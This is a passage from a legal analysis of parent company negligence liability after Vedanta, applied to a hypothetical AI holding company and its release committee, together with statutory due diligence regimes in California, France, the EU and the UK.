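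Invented figures show why HoldCo might be tempted to do without a release committee. Suppose a serious attack would cost the victims £500 million, and LabCo is worth £100 million, all of which would go to them. The committee would cut the chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so the victims' expected loss before compensation would fall from £10 million to £5 million. Without the committee, HoldCo risks only its investment in LabCo, an expected loss of £2 million. If having the committee made HoldCo liable for the other £400 million after every attack, its expected loss would rise to £5 million, even though the committee would halve the risk to the public.

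The answer changes if judges excuse a parent that took reasonable care. Ignoring the committee's running costs, HoldCo would be better off with the committee as long as judges held HoldCo liable after fewer than one attack in four. If defending a claim cost £50 million, win or lose, the share would have to be below one in eight.

Law firms' advice is evidence that parents face this incentive. Clifford Chance's *Risk without borders*, published in 2026 for senior lawyers at British multinationals, describes a "governance paradox", in which regulators and investors expect a parent to oversee its subsidiaries but oversight may create a duty of care. The firm warns that prescriptive policies increase this risk, and suggests that companies consider when to keep group policies to high-level principles and when to set detailed requirements. It lists training, audits and compliance monitoring among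 the activities that claimants rely on.

Simmons & Simmons' *Parent company liability for overseas environmental and human harm* (2026) advises parent companies to keep full records of their involvement in subsidiaries "(or lack thereof)". Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta* recommends that each group deliberately choose either limited intervention or strong oversight. These firms earn fees from companies that worry about being sued, so they have a reason to stress the risk. Their advice shows what a cautious board is likely to hear, but not what boards have done.

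Leaving decisions to the subsidiary can also be safer. Mondaq notes that a parent may know less about local environmental rules than its subsidiary does. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Commentary UK court ruling expands scope of parent company liability* suggests that moving responsibility for human rights checks down to the operating subsidiary may prevent more harm. LabCo's scientists probably know its models better than anyone at HoldCo. But they may be keen to launch a model they have spent a year building, and a committee of people who did not build it may be more willing to ask awkward questions.

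Bradshaw predicted soon after *Vedanta* that parents might retreat from group-wide control and from reporting on it. She also noted that claimants without published information about how a parent runs its subsidiary may struggle to show an arguable case before disclosure. This strengthens the deterrence argument, because even a parent that had managed the dangerous activity could then protect itself by publishing nothing about its role. McCorquodale also accepted that some companies might avoid a duty by not setting proper standards across the group.

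### Why staying out may not pay

Mayer Brown's *Responsible parenting* (2019) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the same ruling. The firm thinks the most effective protection is a compliance programme that the parent properly implements and audits, because this makes a disaster less likely. The firm wrongly reports the Supreme Court as finding that Vedanta owed the villagers a duty, but its practical advice does not depend on that mistake.

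In *Vedanta*, the Hogan Lovells lawyers Hughes-Jennett and Hood (2019) accepted that Route 3 could have a "dissuasive effect" on group policies, but advised companies not to abandon them. They argued that a parent with a duty of care does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and can meet the duty by implementing its policy with reasonable care. They added that a parent with no power over the subsidiary's operations is unlikely to have caused the harm. This last argument would not help HoldCo, because its committee can stop a release.

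Nestor (2019), in *How Companies Should Respond to the Vedanta Ruling*, goes further, saying it is "almost always" wrong for a parent to retreat from supervising its subsidiaries. He wrote for BSR, an organisation that advises companies on sustainability, so he has an interest in encouraging parents to stay involved, unlike a firm that sells cautious legal advice. He argues that an unsupervised subsidiary may have accidents that cost the group far more than it saves by reducing its legal risk, and that a parent will look better in court if it made a real effort. His suggestion that a hands-off approach may not protect the parent is less convincing, because in England it often will, as *Unilever* showed.

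Few parents of AI laboratories could be that hands-off. A company that pays for the chips will usually want a say in what the laboratory builds and when it launches. Clifford Chance warns that formally stating that a subsidiary is autonomous carries little weight if the evidence shows that the parent was directing its work. If HoldCo abolished its safety committee but kept choosing launch dates, it might still owe a duty under Route 1, and it would have lost its best evidence that it had taken care.

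A parent company that claims oversight without exercising it is no safer, because under Route 4 the claim itself can create a duty of care. Hughes-Jennett and Hood tell companies to do what their policies say and to avoid commitments they cannot keep. Ashurst similarly advises parents not to claim more control than they have.

HoldCo could follow this advice without being vague. It might write: "LabCo chooses and runs the tests. HoldCo's release committee reads the results and can refuse a release." This wording would make it easier for a claimant to show that HoldCo had taken on a task, but it would also limit that task to reading the results and deciding on the release. If the committee did that carefully, HoldCo would have a good defence. If HoldCo instead wrote "HoldCo is committed to robust oversight", the public would learn less and a court would have to decide what HoldCo had meant.

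### Whether companies changed their policies after 2019

No published study appears to have measured whether companies rewrote or withdrew their group policies because of *Vedanta*. *Vedanta and Okpabi*, a 2024 article in the *Business Law Review*, discusses a debate about whether the rulings encourage companies to disclose such policies or deter them from doing so, and refers to a "perverse incentive". Predictions differed. Hughes-Jennett and Hood thought that responsible businesses were unlikely to withdraw their policies, while Bradshaw feared a retreat. The company Vedanta was still publishing group-wide policies in 2020, but one company is weak evidence of how others responded.

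The nearest evidence is a survey by BIICL, a London legal research institute, in which most companies did not think existing law made clear which procedures they needed to avoid legal risk over human rights abuses. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A UK failure to prevent mechanism for corporate human rights harms* reports that about 82 per cent said more regulation might help by providing legal certainty. These answers suggest that uncertainty bothers companies, which fits the deterrence argument, but they do not show that any company cut back a policy.

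A proper study might compare English parents' policies before and after April 2019 with those of similar companies elsewhere. It would have to allow for the reporting laws that pushed many companies to publish more in the same period. The wording of AI safety frameworks cannot settle the question, because a developer may avoid exact thresholds when its lawyers fear liability, when the science is young, or when it wants freedom to launch, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies.

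### Weakening a framework or moving the laboratory

Suppose HoldCo's framework requires four weeks of outside testing, and HoldCo cuts this to two weeks to keep up with a competitor. Its duty of care would not prevent the change, because only people who have suffered harm can claim damages for negligence. If a model released after two weeks of testing led to the patient's injury in Leeds, a judge would look at HoldCo's reasons for the change, much as they would if HoldCo had broken its own rule. HoldCo might hesitate to make a reckless change if it expected to have to explain its specialists' written objections in court, but it would have much less reason to hesitate if nobody had questioned the change.

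A court can enforce a binding promise much earlier. If HoldCo had signed a contract with a government agency to test every model for four weeks, the agency could sue as soon as it learned that HoldCo meant to stop testing after two, and might obtain an injunction against the release. In negligence cases, English judges order precautions before any harm only in exceptional circumstances, when the danger is serious and imminent. The Dutch court that ordered Shell's parent to ensure leak detection at Oruma did so more than fifteen years after the oil had escaped.

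Damages may also leave the underlying problem unsolved. Bradshaw regards negligence law as a last resort for protecting the environment, partly because claimants need not spend their compensation cleaning up the river. Similarly, compensating the patient would not retrieve a dangerous model that thousands of people had already copied. Once a possible loss exceeds everything HoldCo owns, the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to guard against a loss ten times larger.

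HoldCo might instead move the laboratory to another company in its group, perhaps abroad. This would make little difference if HoldCo's committee kept approving releases, because the duty would come from the committee's work. English law would also normally apply to an injury in England, wherever the laboratory was.

The other company would not have to belong to HoldCo's group. In *Limbu v Dyson* (2024), 24 migrant workers sued companies in the Dyson group over alleged forced labour at Malaysian factories that supplied it. According to Clifford Chance, the Court of Appeal allowed the claim to proceed in England because the negligence allegations centred on decisions and policies Dyson had made there. The case settled before trial, so no judge decided whether Dyson owed the workers a duty of care.

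HoldCo would be better protected if it sold the laboratory and took no further part in its work. It would not normally be liable for models the buyer released later, but it could still be liable for a release it had carelessly approved before the sale. Others may also try to delay the sale. Simmons & Simmons reports that local authorities and other organisations have recently tried to block the sale or transfer of assets involved in environmental or human harm until the courts have determined liability. Under section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, an English court can also reverse a transfer that a company made at too low a price in order to keep assets from people with claims against it. It could do so if LabCo gave its chips to a sister company to keep them from the patient.

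### Frameworks that the law requires

Large developers can no longer respond to the risk of liability by publishing nothing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required them to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give regulators their safety framework, but they have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

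SB 53 also makes it harder for a large developer to weaken its framework quietly. The developer can still replace four weeks of testing with two, but it must publish any materially changed framework, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days. A group cannot avoid the Act by moving its laboratory into a small company, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act, so an injured person would still have to rely on negligence or some other claim.

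An English judge would probably not treat publication as an assumption of responsibility if the company had to publish. *Poole* supports this view, as does *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006), in which a bank received court orders freezing two customers' accounts but carelessly let money leave them. The tax authority that had obtained the orders sued the bank for its loss. The House of Lords rejected the claim, partly because the bank had to obey the orders and had not voluntarily assumed any responsibility.

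However, as with reports under the Companies Act, this defence covers only what the law required the company to do. SB 53 applies to the company that trains the model. It does not require a separate parent to write the framework, set up a release committee or announce that its board supervises every model, so if HoldCo did these things for LabCo, it did them by choice.

The developer also decides most of what its framework contains. Even if California required LabCo to publish a framework, nobody required HoldCo to copy the hacking threshold from the wrong test. The legal requirement to publish therefore makes little difference under Route 2, and even less under Routes 1 and 3, which depend on what the parent did after the framework was written.

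Compulsory documents can also help claimants by creating a record of what a company knew and how it responded. Law360's *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail* reports lawyers' view that a planned British law on human rights checks could expose companies to more litigation for this reason. Compulsory AI frameworks could have the same effect, which gives developers another reason to write them in general terms.

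### Statutory duties on parent companies

Under *Vedanta*, a parent can reduce its risk of owing a duty of care by involving itself less in its subsidiaries' work. Legislatures can remove that incentive by imposing a duty on every parent above a certain size, regardless of its involvement.

Since 2017, France has required French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, including those of their subsidiaries, to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan must cover serious risks to human rights, health and safety, and the environment, including risks from companies that the parent controls. According to *Corporate Duty to Prevent Human Rights Impacts* (2020), victims can sue for damages if they show that the company breached this duty. They must also prove that the breach caused their loss, which may be as difficult as in an English negligence claim.

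Under the French law, people with a legitimate interest may ask a court to order a company to improve its plan, even before anyone is hurt. In 2023 a Paris court made such an order against the postal group La Poste after a trade union sued. If HoldCo were French and large enough, a campaign group could use this procedure before the attack on the hospital to challenge a plan that did not address the danger of cyberattacks using LabCo's models.

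The EU adopted a broader due diligence directive in 2024 but has since cut it back. The original version would have given victims throughout the EU a common right to compensation. A 2025 amendment, known as "stop-the-clock", postponed some of the deadlines (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*). A second amendment came into force on 18 March 2026 (Exten-Wright, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, 2026). It removed the EU-wide liability rules, so each member state will decide whether victims can claim damages for a breach (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms*, 2026).

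The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of 2,907 companies above the new thresholds, in 1,447 corporate groups. A third of those groups have their headquarters outside the EU. Companies must comply from July 2029, and JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

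The largest American technology groups earn enough in Europe to fall within the directive. The directive may still do little about dangerous models, because it does not generally require companies to check how customers use their products. HoldCo's required checks would probably not cover criminals who bought access to a LabCo model and used it to attack a hospital.

Britain has announced a law but has not yet published a bill. In *Responsible Business Conduct* (Reynolds, 2026), the business secretary told Parliament on 4 November that the government would require businesses with a turnover above £350 million to identify, assess and address risks of human rights abuses and labour exploitation. For foreign businesses, only UK turnover would count towards the threshold. A regulator could order companies to withdraw goods made with forced labour. Reynolds did not mention damages claims or parent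 company liability. The Corporate Justice Coalition (2026), which had campaigned for such a law, welcomed the plan but criticised it for leaving out the environment and questioned whether victims would have real access to justice.

Others had already proposed giving victims a right to sue. In July 2025 a parliamentary committee called for civil claims against companies that failed to prevent forced labour in their supply chains, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK civil society campaign for a new law*. Clifford Chance's *Calls for reform of UK corporate human rights related obligations* (2026) describes a Model Bill under which a company would be responsible for serious human rights harm unless it proved "reasonable due diligence". Its drafters borrowed the idea from the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it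 had adequate procedures.

If a law like this covered AI, HoldCo would gain nothing by disbanding its release committee, because it would need the committee's records to prove a defence of reasonable due diligence. Much would depend on how strictly judges applied that defence. According to Clifford Chance, the Model Bill defines reasonable due diligence as taking one or more of eight listed steps to prevent the harm. If one step were enough, a parent might escape liability by commissioning a safety test and then ignoring the result.
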